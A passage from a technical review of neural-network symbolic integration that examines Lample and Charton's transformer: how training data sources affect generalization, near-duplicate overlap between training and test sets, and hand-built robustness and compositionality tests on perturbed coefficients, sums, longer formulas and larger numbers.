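| IBP | 85.6 / 86.8 / 88.9 | 42.9 / 54.6 / 59.2 | 96.8 / 99.2 / 99.5 | 97.2 / 99.4 / 99.7 |

The network trained only on FWD data solved 96.2% of new FWD problems with 50 candidates, but only 17.2% of BWD problems. The network trained only on BWD data solved 27.5% of FWD problems, and it failed on functions as simple as x⁵·sin(x). Extra candidates helped little, so in most of these failures the correct answer was not among the network's top 50 candidates.

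Lample and Charton attribute the drop to formula length. A network trained on BWD data learns that integration shortens formulas, which is wrong for FWD problems, and one trained on FWD data learns the opposite. The IBP scores fit this explanation fairly well, since IBP problems are about as long as FWD problems and the FWD-trained network does much better on them than the BWD-trained one.

But the generators differ in more than whether solutions are longer or shorter than their problems. The average BWD problem, at 70 tokens, is longer than the longest FWD problem, so the FWD-trained network had to read many formulas longer than any it had seen in training. FWD also keeps only problems that SymPy can integrate. Lample and Charton found that SymPy solves 30% of the BWD test set, which suggests that FWD would have discarded about 70% of those problems. They don't report scores by problem length,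 which would help separate these causes.

Another result counts against length as the main explanation. Lample and Charton later released a network trained on IBP data alone, which solved 85.5% of BWD problems with ten candidates. Its training data consisted mostly of short problems with somewhat longer solutions, so a learned tendency to lengthen formulas should have lowered its score too. The variety of functions in the training data probably matters at least as much as their lengths.

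Mixing the training data closed most of the gap. With 50 candidates, adding IBP data to BWD data raised the score on FWD problems from 27.5% to 56.1%, and also adding FWD data raised it to 94.3%. The network trained on all three datasets scored slightly lower on FWD problems than the FWD-only network, by 1.9 points with 50 candidates and 4.5 points with one.

Lample and Charton conclude that what looks like a generalisation problem results from how they generated the data. It can be both, because the rules of integration are the same for all three test sets, and a network that had learned them would not have dropped to 17.2%. Adding FWD data shows that the network can also learn FWD problems, but not how it would do on problems from a fourth source. Barket and colleagues similarly say it is unclear whether mixing the data removes the overfitting or just teaches the network several sets of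 patterns. They and others have since built new generators, RISCH and LIOUVILLE, partly to produce more balanced data.

Davis claims that the system depends entirely on algebra software that experts had developed over 50 years. It does depend entirely on a program that simplifies formulas, but these scores show that it depends only partly on an existing integrator. All three generators and the verifier need a simplifier, and only FWD needs an integrator. When trained without any data from SymPy's integrator, the network still solved almost all BWD and IBP problems, but it missed over 40% of FWD problems.

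Nor did learning from SymPy confine the network to what SymPy can do. Lample and Charton found that their FWD-trained network sometimes solved problems that SymPy could not, such as

x²·(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x·tan(x) + 1,

whose integral is x²·tan(x) + x. They give examples but no count, and overall the network solved fewer BWD problems than SymPy did.

### Near-duplicates of training problems

Lample and Charton removed exact duplicates from their test sets, but a test formula can still be almost the same as a training formula. After the integration work came out, Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues updated their 2019 paper, *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, with a measurement of how often this happens. They replaced every constant with a placeholder, so that 3·cos(4x) and 5·cos(2x) both become CONST·cos(CONST·x), and counted how many test problems then matched a training problem.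 They repeated the count after also turning every minus sign into a plus sign.

Piotrowski and colleagues' table gives the number of test problems without a match, and subtracting that from the total gives the number with one. They also quote the accuracy of Lample and Charton's transformer on each dataset. The last column is a lower bound calculated from these figures.

| Test set | Problems | Match after replacing constants | Match after replacing constants and signs | Accuracy | Lowest possible accuracy on problems without a match |
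|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWD | 9,319 | 1,898 (20.4%) | 2,320 (24.9%) | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| FWD | 9,986 | 5,582 (55.9%) | 6,489 (65.0%) | 97.2% | 92.0% |
| IBP | 7,777 | 5,432 (69.8%) | 5,882 (75.6%) | 99.3% | 97.1% |

Piotrowski and colleagues give the overlap for IBP as 75% in their text, and Shafiq and colleagues write that up to 74% of the test expressions are very similar to training expressions. The correct figure, from the table, is 75.6%, and it applies only to IBP. The share for the three test sets together is 54%.

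Much of the overlap occurs because the problems are short. The 66,847 formulas with two operators reduce to 1,426 templates when a single placeholder replaces all ten integers. With three operators, about 8.6 million formulas reduce to 52,670 templates. A training set with tens of millions of pairs can cover most of the short templates that its generator tends to produce. BWD problems are much longer, so they have far more possible templates and fewer matches.

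The count may miss some near-duplicates. Piotrowski and colleagues equate constants with digits, and if they replaced digits one at a time, 7x and 12x would not match. The count may also include pairs that are not very similar as integration problems. Changing one sign turns 1/(x² + 1) into 1/(x² − 1), which changes the integral from an arctangent to a logarithm. A changed exponent can matter just as much, since the integral of x³·sin(x) has four terms and the integral of x⁵·sin(x) has six. Piotrowski and colleagues write only of matching "examples", so it is unclear whether the solutions had to match too.

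Barket and colleagues suggest that the overlap may be data leakage, in which the training data contains the information a model is supposed to predict. Most of the FWD and IBP test problems closely resemble a training problem, so those test sets are weak evidence of how the transformer handles unfamiliar problems. But the overlap can't account for most of the transformer's success. The transformer failed on 0.4% of the BWD problems, or about 37. Even if all 37 were among the 6,999 problems without a match, it would still have solved 99.5% of those. This assumes that the quoted accuracies hold for the test sets that Piotrowski and colleagues audited.

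If near-duplicates were the main reason for the high scores, networks should also do best on IBP and worst on BWD. Piotrowski and colleagues trained two smaller networks of their own on the same data, and both did best on BWD:

| Network | BWD | IBP | FWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM, about one hour of training | 18.4% | 17.7% | 14.8% |
| Default OpenNMT model, two hours of training | 67.7% | 64.5% | 55.7% |
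| Lample and Charton's transformer | 99.6% | 99.3% | 97.2% |

The datasets have the same order of difficulty for all three networks, and average solution length follows that order, rising from 21 tokens for BWD to 50 for FWD. Three datasets are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern is consistent with longer solutions giving a network more chances to make a mistake.

A more direct test would be to remove the near-duplicates and score the network again. Piotrowski and colleagues did this for a different task, rewriting polynomials in a standard form. Between 5% and 15% of the test polynomials differed from a training polynomial only in the names of the variables, and removing them lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. They did not repeat the test for integration, and they describe their analysis of the integration data as initial.

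The audit also doesn't show that the network can solve every problem whose template it has seen. A network can learn the form of a solution without learning the arithmetic. For the template CONST·cos(CONST·x), the general rule is to divide the first constant by the second, which gives the right coefficient for any pair of numbers. In the polynomial experiments, 18% to 64% of the wrong outputs, depending on the dataset, were wrong only in their constants, which were usually too small. The neural sequence integrator made the same kind of error when it integrated 13·cos(83x) as sin(83x)/17, where only the coefficient is wrong and should be 13/83.

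## Hand-built tests on problems close to solved ones

Because the network can get only the coefficient wrong, a direct test is to keep the form of a problem, change its numbers, and count how often the network fails. Welleck and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the released network to measure its robustness. They call a network robust if, whenever it solves a problem, it also solves nearby problems covered by the same rule. For example, a robust network that can integrate 26x⁴² can also integrate 53x⁴², because both require raising the exponent to 43 and dividing by 43.

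### From solved problems to neighbors

The measurement starts with a set X of problems that the network solves. The tester generates a neighborhood N(x) of similar problems for each x in X, pools the neighborhoods, and computes Fail@k on the pool. The failure rate on X is zero by construction, and it would also be zero on the pool if the network were perfectly robust.

The definition depends on what counts as near. In their hand-built tests, Welleck and colleagues used templates, which are formulas with blanks for numbers or for a whole function, such as k·f. Each template adds one operation to the tree of a problem or changes a few of the numbers in it. (They also had a program search for nearby failures, which needs less guidance from the tester.)

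The researchers built two suites. One uses seven simple functions, each with 1,000 different pairs of coefficients, k₁ and k₂, drawn at random from 1 to 100. That range contains nearly all the positive integers in the training data. The researchers chose these functions because longer problems are made of them and because, they say, users often enter them. They give no usage data. This suite departs slightly from the definition because the pairs are random and don't start from a solved problem. Its failure rates show how consistently the network applies one rule across a family of problems.

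The other suite starts from problems in the validation set, which Lample and Charton had held out from training. Welleck and colleagues took 100 that the network solved and multiplied or divided each by ten values of k between 1 and 100. They took 1,000 solved problems for each of the other two templates, which add exp(x) or log(x).

In the table below, F is the integral of f, and the last three columns give the percentage of problems the network failed.

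| Problem | A correct integral | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁·log(k₂x) | k₁x·(log(k₂x) − 1) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k₁x | (k₁/2)·x² | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k₁x⁴² | (k₁/43)·x⁴³ | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| k₁·exp(k₂x) | (k₁/k₂)·exp(k₂x) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| k₁·sin(k₂x) | −(k₁/k₂)·cos(k₂x) | 29.7 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| k₁·cos(k₂x) | (k₁/k₂)·sin(k₂x) | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| k₁·tan(k₂x) | −(k₁/k₂)·log(cos(k₂x)) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 13.9 |
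| f/k | F/k | 13.7 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| k·f | k·F | 16.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| f + exp(x) | F + exp(x) | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| f + log(x) | F + x·log(x) − x | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

### How large the failure rates are

The network never failed on k₁x or k₁·log(k₂x), but its top answer was wrong for 24% to 46% of the problems in the other five families. A first-year calculus student can do these integrals in one line. The network solved nearly all the BWD test problems, which are on average several times longer.

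The results for the perturbed validation problems are milder. With ten candidates, the network fails on 4.4% of FWD problems and about 0.5% of BWD and IBP problems in the ordinary test sets. Its Fail@10 is 1.6% after adding exp(x) and 3.2% after adding log(x). Both are within that range, so these two changes do little harm. Multiplying by a constant raises the rate to 5.8%, and dividing by a constant raises it to 12.0%. For each of the four changes, the network's top answer was still correct on at least 83.7% of problems, so *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* overstates the result when it says the work shows that the network can't handle small changes to problems it solves.

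Extra candidates help some families much more than others. For k₁x⁴², a correct answer was in the top ten for all but 6.1% of the problems and in the top fifty for every one. Someone with a verifier would therefore hardly notice the 45.5%. For k₁·exp(k₂x), about half of the problems that the top answer missed were still unsolved with fifty candidates. (A search with 500 candidates solved most of the rest.)

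For the families with two coefficients, 1,000 random pairs give a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the small differences in Fail@1 between exponentials, sines and cosines may be chance. The k₁x and k₁x⁴² families have only one coefficient, so each of these rows covers at most about 100 distinct problems. The rates for k₁x⁴², 45.5% and 6.1%, match 45 and 6 failures out of 99, so the test may well have covered every coefficient from 1 to 99. If so, the 45.5% has no sampling error for those coefficients, but it applies only to the exponent 42.

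Timeouts, which count as correct answers, were rare for the simple functions and so can't have lowered those rates much.

### Copying, halving and dividing

The solutions in the table explain much of the pattern. Integrating k₁·log(k₂x) only requires copying the two coefficients into the right places, and integrating k₁x requires halving k₁. The five families the network often fails require dividing k₁ by k₂ in four cases and by 43 in the fifth. Welleck and colleagues conclude that the network learned to copy coefficients and to divide by 2, but did not perfectly learn to divide by 43 or by an arbitrary k₂.

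The perturbed validation problems fit this account. Adding exp(x) to a problem adds exp(x) to its solution without changing the existing coefficients, while multiplying the problem by k can change all of them.

However, the division is usually easier than it sounds. The coefficient in the integral of 17·cos(83x) is 17/83, which is already in lowest terms, so the network could write it by copying both numbers. About 61% of the pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 100 have no common factor. For the rest, the network doesn't need to reduce the fraction, because the verifier would accept 30·sin(39x)/39 as well as 10·sin(39x)/13. The coefficient in the integral of k₁x⁴² is k₁/43, which is in lowest terms for every k₁ up to 100 except 43 and 86, because 43 is prime.

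Most of the failures therefore can't come from arithmetic that the problem itself requires. The network reduced 30/39 correctly but failed on 17/83, which is already in lowest terms. Training may have created the difficulty, because Lample and Charton simplified the solutions beforehand. The network would have seen 10/13 rather than 30/39, so it had to learn when to copy two numbers and when to replace them with smaller ones. Comparing failure rates for pairs with and without a common factor would test this, and the predictions that Welleck and colleagues released should make that possible.

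### Two wrong answers worked through

For 17·cos(83x), the answer has the form c·sin(83x). Its derivative is 83c·cos(83x), so c has to satisfy

83 × c = 17.

The integral of 17·cos(83x) is sin(83x) with a coefficient of 17/83, or about 0.205. The network's top answer was sin(83x)/17, which has a coefficient of 1/17, or about 0.059. Differentiating that answer gives (83/17)·cos(83x), with a coefficient of about 4.9 instead of 17. The function sin(83x) is correct, but the network put the 17 in the denominator and left the 83 out of the coefficient. It gave the same wrong answer for 13·cos(83x).

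The other examples that Welleck and colleagues print for these families have the same kind of error:

| Problem | Coefficient needed | Coefficient in the top answer | Coefficient after differentiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30·cos(39x) | 10/13 | 10/13 | 30 ✓ |
| 17·cos(83x) | 17/83 | 1/17 | 83/17 |
| 34·cos(77x) | 34/77 | 1 | 77 |
| 26x⁴² | 26/43 | 26/43 | 26 ✓ |
| 88x⁴² | 88/43 | 8 | 344 |
| 53x⁴² | 53/43 | 1 | 43 |

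The network also wrote its answer to 53x⁴² in an odd form, (x⁴⁴ + x)/x, which simplifies to x⁴³ + 1. The added 1 is acceptable because its derivative is zero, but the coefficient 53/43 is missing from x⁴³.

A different mistake appears in 2x⁴² + 22, a problem that came from the automated search. One way to write the integral is

2x⁴³/43 + 22x,

which needs no calculation beyond adding 1 to the exponent. Another way is to put both terms over 43. This turns 22x into 946x/43, because 22 × 43 = 946. Taking out the common factor 2x then leaves half of 946, or 11 × 43, inside the bracket:

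11 × 43 = 430 + 43 = 473, so the integral is 2x(x⁴² + 473)/43.

For the integral of 2x⁴² + 22, the network answered 2x(x⁴² + 469)/43, which has the correct form, but 469 should be 473. For 2x⁴² + 21, it answered x(2x⁴² + 903)/43, which is correct because 21 × 43 = 903.

Welleck and colleagues print both answers after SymPy has simplified them, so the network may have arranged them differently. But if it had copied 22x as a separate term, the constant in the derivative would have been 22. The constant was 938/43, which suggests that the network put the constant term over 43 itself and made its mistake in a multiplication it didn't need to do.

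### The tester's choice of template

Templates make failures easy to interpret. In the k₁·cos(k₂x) family, only the two coefficients vary, so they must explain why a network solves one problem and fails another. A 4.4% failure rate on a mixed test set doesn't show what the failed problems have in common.

But a template's failure rate depends heavily on the tester's choices. Welleck and colleagues give no failure rate for k₁ times any other large power of x, so it is unclear whether the exponent 42 is typical. An average over the whole suite would mean little, because adding families like k₁x would lower it and adding families like k₁x⁴² would raise it. The rates also don't predict how often the network's users would get wrong answers, because that depends on which problems they give it. A standard collection of problems would help, but Shafiq and colleagues report that the field has not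 agreed on one. They suggest the more than 72,000 problems written for Rubi, a rule-based integration system, as a possible source.

The templates also define nearness by the shape of the formula, but formulas with the same shape can differ in how close they are to the training data. The problems 2·cos(3x) and 17·cos(83x) have the same tree, but the generators drew only small integers, and larger ones arose in later processing. A short problem with both a 17 and an 83 was probably rare, even though each number was common enough on its own. Some of these tests may therefore have been further from the training data than the word "nearby" suggests. That could help explain the failures, but they still count as failures because the rule for integrating k₁·cos(k₂x) is the same for every pair of nonzero numbers.

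The method resembles the contrast sets that Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed for language tests, in which experts make small changes to test items that usually change the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues relied on people because a program that writes such changes would usually have to be able to solve the task already. Integration avoids this problem, because the verifier doesn't need a reference answer. (Testers have since applied similar changes to large language models, as in *ASyMOB* (2025).)

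Gardner and colleagues also use a stricter score, contrast consistency, which credits a model for a set of neighboring items only if it answers all of them correctly. This score is closer to the definition of a robust network than an average failure rate is, and the two can differ widely. For example, the 16.3% failure rate for k·f means 163 failures among 1,000 problems, made from 100 originals with ten multipliers each. If the failures were concentrated in as few originals as possible, the network would have solved all ten versions of 83 originals. If they were spread out, it might not have solved all ten versions of any original. The published rate is compatible with both cases, which would need different explanations, the first about particular functions and the second about particular numbers.

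Tests like these can reveal a weakness but can't prove that there is none. Gardner and colleagues make this point about contrast sets, and it also applies to the zeros in the table. The network integrated k₁x correctly for every coefficient tested, yet it failed on the constant −104, an even simpler problem that no template in either suite would have produced.

### Letting software handle the constants

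An obvious objection is that the network should not be doing this arithmetic at all. Because the integral of k·f is k times the integral of f, a few lines of code could remove the constant, pass f to the network and multiply the answer by k afterwards. A substitution could remove the inner coefficient too:

∫ 17·cos(83x) dx = 17 · ∫ cos(83x) dx = (17/83) · ∫ cos(u) du, where u = 83x.

The network would then only have to integrate cos(u), and software would do the division exactly.

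*AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024) describes a transformer with only 10 million parameters that works step by step instead of writing the integral directly. At each step, it chooses a part of the formula and a rule to apply to it, such as taking a constant outside the integral or making a substitution, and a symbolic engine carries out the step. The engine rejects invalid steps, so any integral the system completes should be correct.

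They tested the system on most of the same templates and printed the results beside the Fail@10 figures of Welleck and colleagues:

| Problem | Neural sequence integrator, Fail@10 | AlphaIntegrator, Fail@5 |
|---|---|---|
| k₁·log(k₂x) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k₁x | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k₁x⁴² | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| k₁·exp(k₂x) | 20.8% | 6.2% |
| k₁·sin(k₂x) | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| k₁·cos(k₂x) | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| k₁·tan(k₂x) | 17.4% | 14.1% |
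| f/k | 12.0% | 0.2% |
| k·f | 5.8% | 0.1% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. Ünsal and colleagues report drawing coefficients from 1 to 50, while the neural sequence integrator was tested with coefficients up to 100. The "5" in their Fail@5 is the beam width at each step of a search that can try many sequences of steps, not the number of finished answers. The two systems also had different training data. A cleaner test of the objection would keep the 2019 network, remove the constants and run the same problems again.

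Even so, the near-zero failure rates for sines, cosines and constant multiples are good evidence that an exact engine can repair most of the failures in those families. Ünsal and colleagues believe this is mainly because their model only has to recognize a pattern, copy part of the formula and pick a rule, and never has to do arithmetic. But the system still failed on 14.1% of the tangent problems, even though the engine has a rule that rewrites tan(x) as sin(x)/cos(x), after which a substitution finishes the problem. The model probably didn't propose the right sequence of steps, since software does the division and faulty division therefore can't be the cause. When this happens, the user gets no answer, which is better than a wrong one.

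Handing the constants to software makes sense for someone who wants a working integrator, and other researchers have divided the work in a similar way. Shafiq and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Sharma and colleagues in which a network recommends the next rule to SymPy's step-by-step integrator, reducing the number of steps it needs to about a sixth.

Removing the constant factor k before running the network doesn't change what the original tests found. The network failed on some problems it had solved once they were multiplied by k, so it had not learned the rule for constant factors from its training examples, even though that rule is among the simplest in calculus.

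Removing constant factors would not fix every error in a constant. For example, taking the 2 out of 2x⁴² + 22 leaves x⁴² + 11, whose integral over a common denominator is (x⁴³ + 473x)/43. The network would still have to multiply 11 by 43, which it got wrong before, unless the software also split the sum and sent it x⁴² and 11 separately.

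## Hand-built tests on sums, longer expressions and larger numbers

Software can split x⁴² + 11 into two problems because integration obeys the sum rule:

∫ (f + g) = ∫ f + ∫ g.

To test whether the neural sequence integrator follows this rule, Welleck and colleagues added together problems it had already solved. They also gave it formulas with more operators than it had trained on, and simple formulas with larger numbers.

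### k-compositionality

Let X be a set of problems that the network solves. Welleck and colleagues call the network k-compositional with respect to X and an operation if it solves every problem that the operation can make from k members of X. For addition, this means that

m(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k) = 0 for all f₁, …, f_k in X,

where m is 0 for a solved problem and 1 for a failure. Here k is the number of terms in the sum, whereas in Fail@k it is the number of candidate answers.

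The definition allows any operation that joins two formulas, but Welleck and colleagues tested only addition. Multiplication would be an unfair test because no rule gives the integral of a product from the integrals of its factors. For example, exp(x) and 1/x both have elementary integrals, but their product, exp(x)/x, doesn't.

One failed sum shows that a network is not k-compositional, but proving that it is would require testing every possible sum, and 2,000 problems form about two million pairs. Welleck and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 random sums of each size and measured the failure rate.

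Welleck and colleagues took the terms from three sets of solved problems. The first contains powers of the form x^c and x^(1/c), with c up to 1,000. The second contains simple functions with coefficients, such as 14·cos(58x). According to the notes in their code repository, these functions come from the verified results of the earlier coefficient tests. The third contains problems of at most 20 tokens from the validation data for FWD, BWD and IBP.

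| Terms drawn from | Number of terms | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | 2 | 84.9% | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Powers | 3 | 99.5% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| Powers | 4 | 99.8% | 97.4% | 86.2% |
| Functions with coefficients | 2 | 29.2% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| Functions with coefficients | 3 | 61.0% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Functions with coefficients | 4 | 60.0% | 38.7% | 23.1% |
| Validation problems | 2 | 15.0% | 14.5% | 6.8% |
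| Validation problems | 3 | 43.6% | 36.5% | 21.5% |
| Validation problems | 4 | 79.2% | 69.0% | 52.5% |

The failure rate for single terms is zero in all three sets because Welleck and colleagues kept only problems that the network solved. A network that applied the sum rule reliably would have a failure rate of zero in every row of the table.

### Three wrong answers

The network integrates x²⁰⁹ correctly as x²¹⁰/210 and x⁷⁶⁴ as x⁷⁶⁵/765. The integral of x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ is therefore

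x²¹⁰/210 + x⁷⁶⁵/765.

The network's top answer was x²⁰⁵/205, which is the integral of x²⁰⁴. The network followed the rule for powers (add 1 to the exponent and divide by the result) but started from the wrong exponent and left out the second term. The sum is only 13 tokens long in prefix notation, so its length probably wasn't the problem.

In another example, the network kept both terms but got both wrong. For x^(1/3) + x^(1/606), it answered

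(3/5)·x^(5/3) + (6/613)·x^(613/606).

The first term is a correct integral of x^(2/3), not of x^(1/3). The derivative of the second term is x^(7/606)/101, which has the wrong exponent and coefficient. The network had integrated each power correctly on its own, giving (606/607)·x^(607/606) for the second.

The third example is 14·cos(58x) + 46·cos(84x). The correct answer is (7/29)·sin(58x) + (23/42)·sin(84x), and the network had produced both of these terms when it solved the problems separately. For the sum, its answer was sin(59x)·cos(x), which looks unrelated to the problem. But a standard identity turns this product into a sum:

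sin(59x)·cos(x) = sin(58x)/2 + sin(60x)/2.

One of the two sines is therefore right, although its coefficient is 1/2 instead of 7/29. The other has 60x instead of 84x. The network may have written the answer as a sum, if Welleck and colleagues simplified it with SymPy before printing it, as they did with other answers.

In all three cases, the network made mistakes on terms it had integrated correctly as separate problems. So it was not integrating each term as before and adding the results.

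### Why some sums are harder than others

The sum rule is the same for all three sets of terms, but the failure rates for two terms range from 15.0% to 84.9%. The power sums have the highest rates, and they combine addition with large numbers. Fewer than 1% of the positive integers in a sample of the training data were above 100, but about 99% of the two-term power sums contain at least one such number if the solved powers are spread evenly up to 1,000. The network can handle one large number in a problem like x⁷⁶⁴, but training problems with two must have been much rarer. Testing sums of powers with exponents below 100 would show how much of the 84.9% comes from the large numbers and how much from the addition.

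The sums of functions with coefficients come close to such a test, since their coefficients are at most 100. The network's top answer was wrong for 29.2% of the two-term sums. But the network had solved only some of the individual problems in families such as k₁·cos(k₂x). Its success on 14·cos(58x) may therefore have depended on exactly how the problem was written, and adding anything to the formula could have made the network fail.

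The validation sums largely avoid both problems. Their terms are ordinary test problems, and the 20-token limit keeps the sums within the range of training lengths. Four 20-token terms and three plus signs make 83 tokens, while BWD training problems average 70 tokens and the longest has 450. Length alone therefore can't explain why the failure rate rises to 79.2%.

But the 20-token limit doesn't apply to solutions. It excludes most BWD problems, so most terms probably came from FWD and IBP unless the researchers deliberately balanced the three sources. A sum of four FWD problems would have about 79 tokens and its solution about 201, based on the averages that Lample and Charton report. The training data contains hardly any pairs like this, so length could still explain some of the failures on three and four terms. The network's top answer was wrong for 15.0% of two-term sums, which are closer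 to the training data.

The failure rate also depends on the second term. In the earlier tests on solved validation problems, the top answer failed on only 3.3% when exp(x) was added and 5.3% when log(x) was added. Those tests had no 20-token limit, so the comparison with 15.0% is rough, but it suggests that the network handles a sum well if one term is short and familiar, even though the rule applies equally to any second term.

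### How the failure rate changes with more terms

The network could fail more often on longer sums simply because they give it more chances to make a mistake. If each term went wrong independently with probability p, the network would solve a sum of n terms with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 15.0% failure rate on two-term validation sums gives a p of about 7.8%, which predicts failure rates of about 22% for three terms and 28% for four. The actual rates were 43.6% and 79.2%, so each added term seems to make the others harder to integrate. The failure rates for the other two sets also exceed the predictions from their two-term sums.

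Welleck and colleagues write that the failure rate for simple functions rises towards 100% as the number of terms grows. It does for sums of powers, but for functions with coefficients it stays at about 60% from three terms to four. With 1,000 sums of each size, the difference between 61.0% and 60.0% could easily be chance.

The Fail@50 figures are less regular. For powers, the rate rises from 70.8% to 91.3% and then falls to 86.2%. That drop is too large to be chance, but sums of four powers are probably not easier than sums of three. SymPy may have timed out more often on the longer sums, and a timeout counts as a correct answer. Welleck and colleagues dropped that rule only for validation sums, where Fail@50 rises with every added term.

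They also claim that checking 50 candidates does not bring the failure rate on power sums below 90%, but their table shows this only for sums of three powers.

The extra candidates helped much more with some sums than with others. Going from one candidate to fifty removed about 70% of the failures for sums of two functions with coefficients, but only about 17% for sums of two powers. For sums of two validation problems, using ten candidates instead of one solved only five more sums out of 1,000, while using fifty cut the failure rate by more than half.

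### Splitting the sum before using the network

As with constant factors, someone could object that software should handle the sum rule. With only a few lines of code and one run of the network per term, a program could send each term to the network separately and add the results. This would bring the failure rate to zero on every sum in the table, since the network had already solved all the terms.

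However, always splitting sums would break some problems that have a solution. The derivative of exp(x)/x is

exp(x)/x − exp(x)/x²,

so this difference has an elementary integral, but neither of its terms does. A program that splits it would send the network two impossible problems. Such cases are common in BWD data because the product rule turns the derivative of a product into a sum. The network's strong results on BWD problems show that it often recognizes when terms belong together, and automatic splitting would throw this ability away.

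A better program would first try the whole problem and split it only if no candidate passes the verifier. It would sometimes have to try several groupings, because two terms may need to stay together while a third can be integrated alone. Four terms can be grouped in 15 ways, including leaving them all together and separating them all, so this is practical for short sums. The program would also have to expand some products before splitting them, since (x + 1)·cos(x) becomes a sum of two terms only after multiplying out.

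Splitting a sum into its terms would help users, but it would not mean that the network had learned the sum rule. It also would not help with a single term that is too complicated for the network.

### Expressions with more operators

The formulas behind the training data had at most 15 operators. Welleck and colleagues kept Lample and Charton's process for generating problems but raised this limit in steps to 35. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows how often one of the other nine candidates was correct when the top answer failed.

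| Operators | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Failures fixed by nine more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 (as in training) | 1.6% | 0.4% | 75% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 1.9% | 82% |
| 25 | 17.2% | 7.2% | 58% |
| 30 | 37.1% | 24.4% | 34% |
| 35 | 59.2% | 49.0% | 17% |

The network extrapolates somewhat. At 20 operators, a third more than in training, checking ten candidates with a verifier still solves about 98% of the problems, which is better than the network does on ordinary FWD test problems. Performance then drops quickly, and extra candidates help less and less. At 35 operators, the network fails on nearly half of the problems even with ten candidates.

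The true failure rates may be higher, because long formulas take longer to simplify and timeouts count as correct. Welleck and colleagues don't report how many timeouts there were in this test.

They also don't say which of the three generators they used. The 0.4% failure rate on formulas of the usual size is close to the network's rates on BWD and IBP problems, and far below its 4.4% on FWD problems. BWD seems the most likely because it can produce large problems without integrating anything or looking up earlier solutions. If they used BWD, the operators were counted in the solution, and the network had to read the solution's derivative, which is much longer. For deeply nested functions, the derivative's length grows roughly with the square of the solution's size, so going from 15 to 35 operators would make the problem about five times as long. For sums of simple terms, the length grows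 only in proportion to the solution's size, so the increase would be smaller.

The raised setting is a maximum, so a batch could also contain smaller formulas, but the batch in the last row can't have contained many. If its sizes had been spread evenly from 1 to 35, the network would have had to fail on essentially every formula with more than 15 operators to reach a failure rate of 59.2%. That doesn't fit its failure rate of 10.7% at 20 operators.

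The cause of these failures is harder to identify than with sums, because the test changes several things at once and any of them could make the problems harder. A larger random formula gives a longer problem and a longer solution. Its tree is usually deeper, and it contains combinations of functions that the network has never seen. Differentiating it can also produce larger numbers, since each power and each inner coefficient contributes a factor. The number of possible formulas grows too. By Lample and Charton's counting formula, it increases about 200-fold with each extra operator, from about 10³⁴ at 15 operators to more than 10⁷⁹ at 35.

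The researchers know that the network can integrate each term of a sum on its own, so if it fails on the sum, the failure must come from combining the terms. This makes sums a better test than larger random formulas of whether the network has learned a particular rule. The random formulas are a better guide to how the network would do on bigger problems in general, because they also include products, quotients and nested functions.

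The two designs could be combined by adding pairs of solved formulas with 14 operators each and comparing the resulting 29-operator sums with random formulas of the same size. If the network failed about equally often on both kinds of formula, size would be the likelier explanation, but if it failed much more often on the random ones, their other features would have to matter too. Welleck and colleagues report no such comparison.

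### Larger numbers

The test of larger numbers changes the problems least, because it keeps the expression trees of the simple functions with coefficients and only makes the coefficients larger.

To find out which numbers were common in training, Welleck and colleagues counted the integers in 100,000 sequences sampled from each of the FWD and BWD training sets.

| Range | Share of positive integers |
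|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 99.4% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 to 1,999 | 0.096% |
| 10,000 to 19,999 | 0.005% |

They describe these figures as rough. The sample leaves out IBP data, and the method probably misses the numbers inside fractions. It counts the nodes that SymPy classifies as integers, but SymPy stores a fraction like 10/13 as one number of a different type. Most of the coefficients in the solutions to these problems are such fractions.

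Large numbers appeared in the released FWD and BWD sets, but rarely. If the average problem contained just one positive integer, the sets would include about 130,000 integers from 1,000 to 1,999, or about 130 examples of each value, spread over all kinds of formulas. The network could have learned to process such numbers, but a particular one would seldom have appeared inside a cosine.

The effect of larger coefficients depends on the function. The network still performs well on k₁x and k₁·log(k₂x) with large coefficients. For k₁·exp(k₂x), k₁·sin(k₂x), k₁·cos(k₂x) and k₁·tan(k₂x), the failure rate rises steeply toward 100% as the coefficients grow. Even with coefficients up to 100, the network's top answer failed 24% to 30% of the time on these four families.

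The good results on the first two families rule out the simplest explanation, that the network can't read or write large numbers. It successfully copies both coefficients into the answer when it integrates k₁·log(k₂x). It can also add 1 to a three-digit exponent and write the result twice, as it did for x⁷⁶⁴.

Harder division does not fully explain the failures either. However large the coefficients are, about 61% of random pairs have no common factor, and for those the network only has to copy the two numbers into the answer. If it did that correctly, its failure rate in the sine, cosine and exponential families would level off at around 39% even if it got every other division wrong. Instead, the rate approaches 100%, so the network must also fail on most of the problems that only require copying, even though it can copy large numbers into the answer for a logarithm.

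*Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* also criticizes Lample and Charton's training data for its restricted range of constants and for the gaps in coverage left by random sampling. Its own training set instead combines elementary functions systematically by multiplying them.

More examples with large numbers would probably help, but some networks have learned to handle larger numbers without them. Lample and Charton cite Kaiser and Sutskever, who trained a network on binary numbers of up to 20 digits and found that it could add and multiply much longer ones without error. That network was designed specifically for this kind of calculation, whereas the neural sequence integrator is a standard transformer that treats digits like any other symbols.

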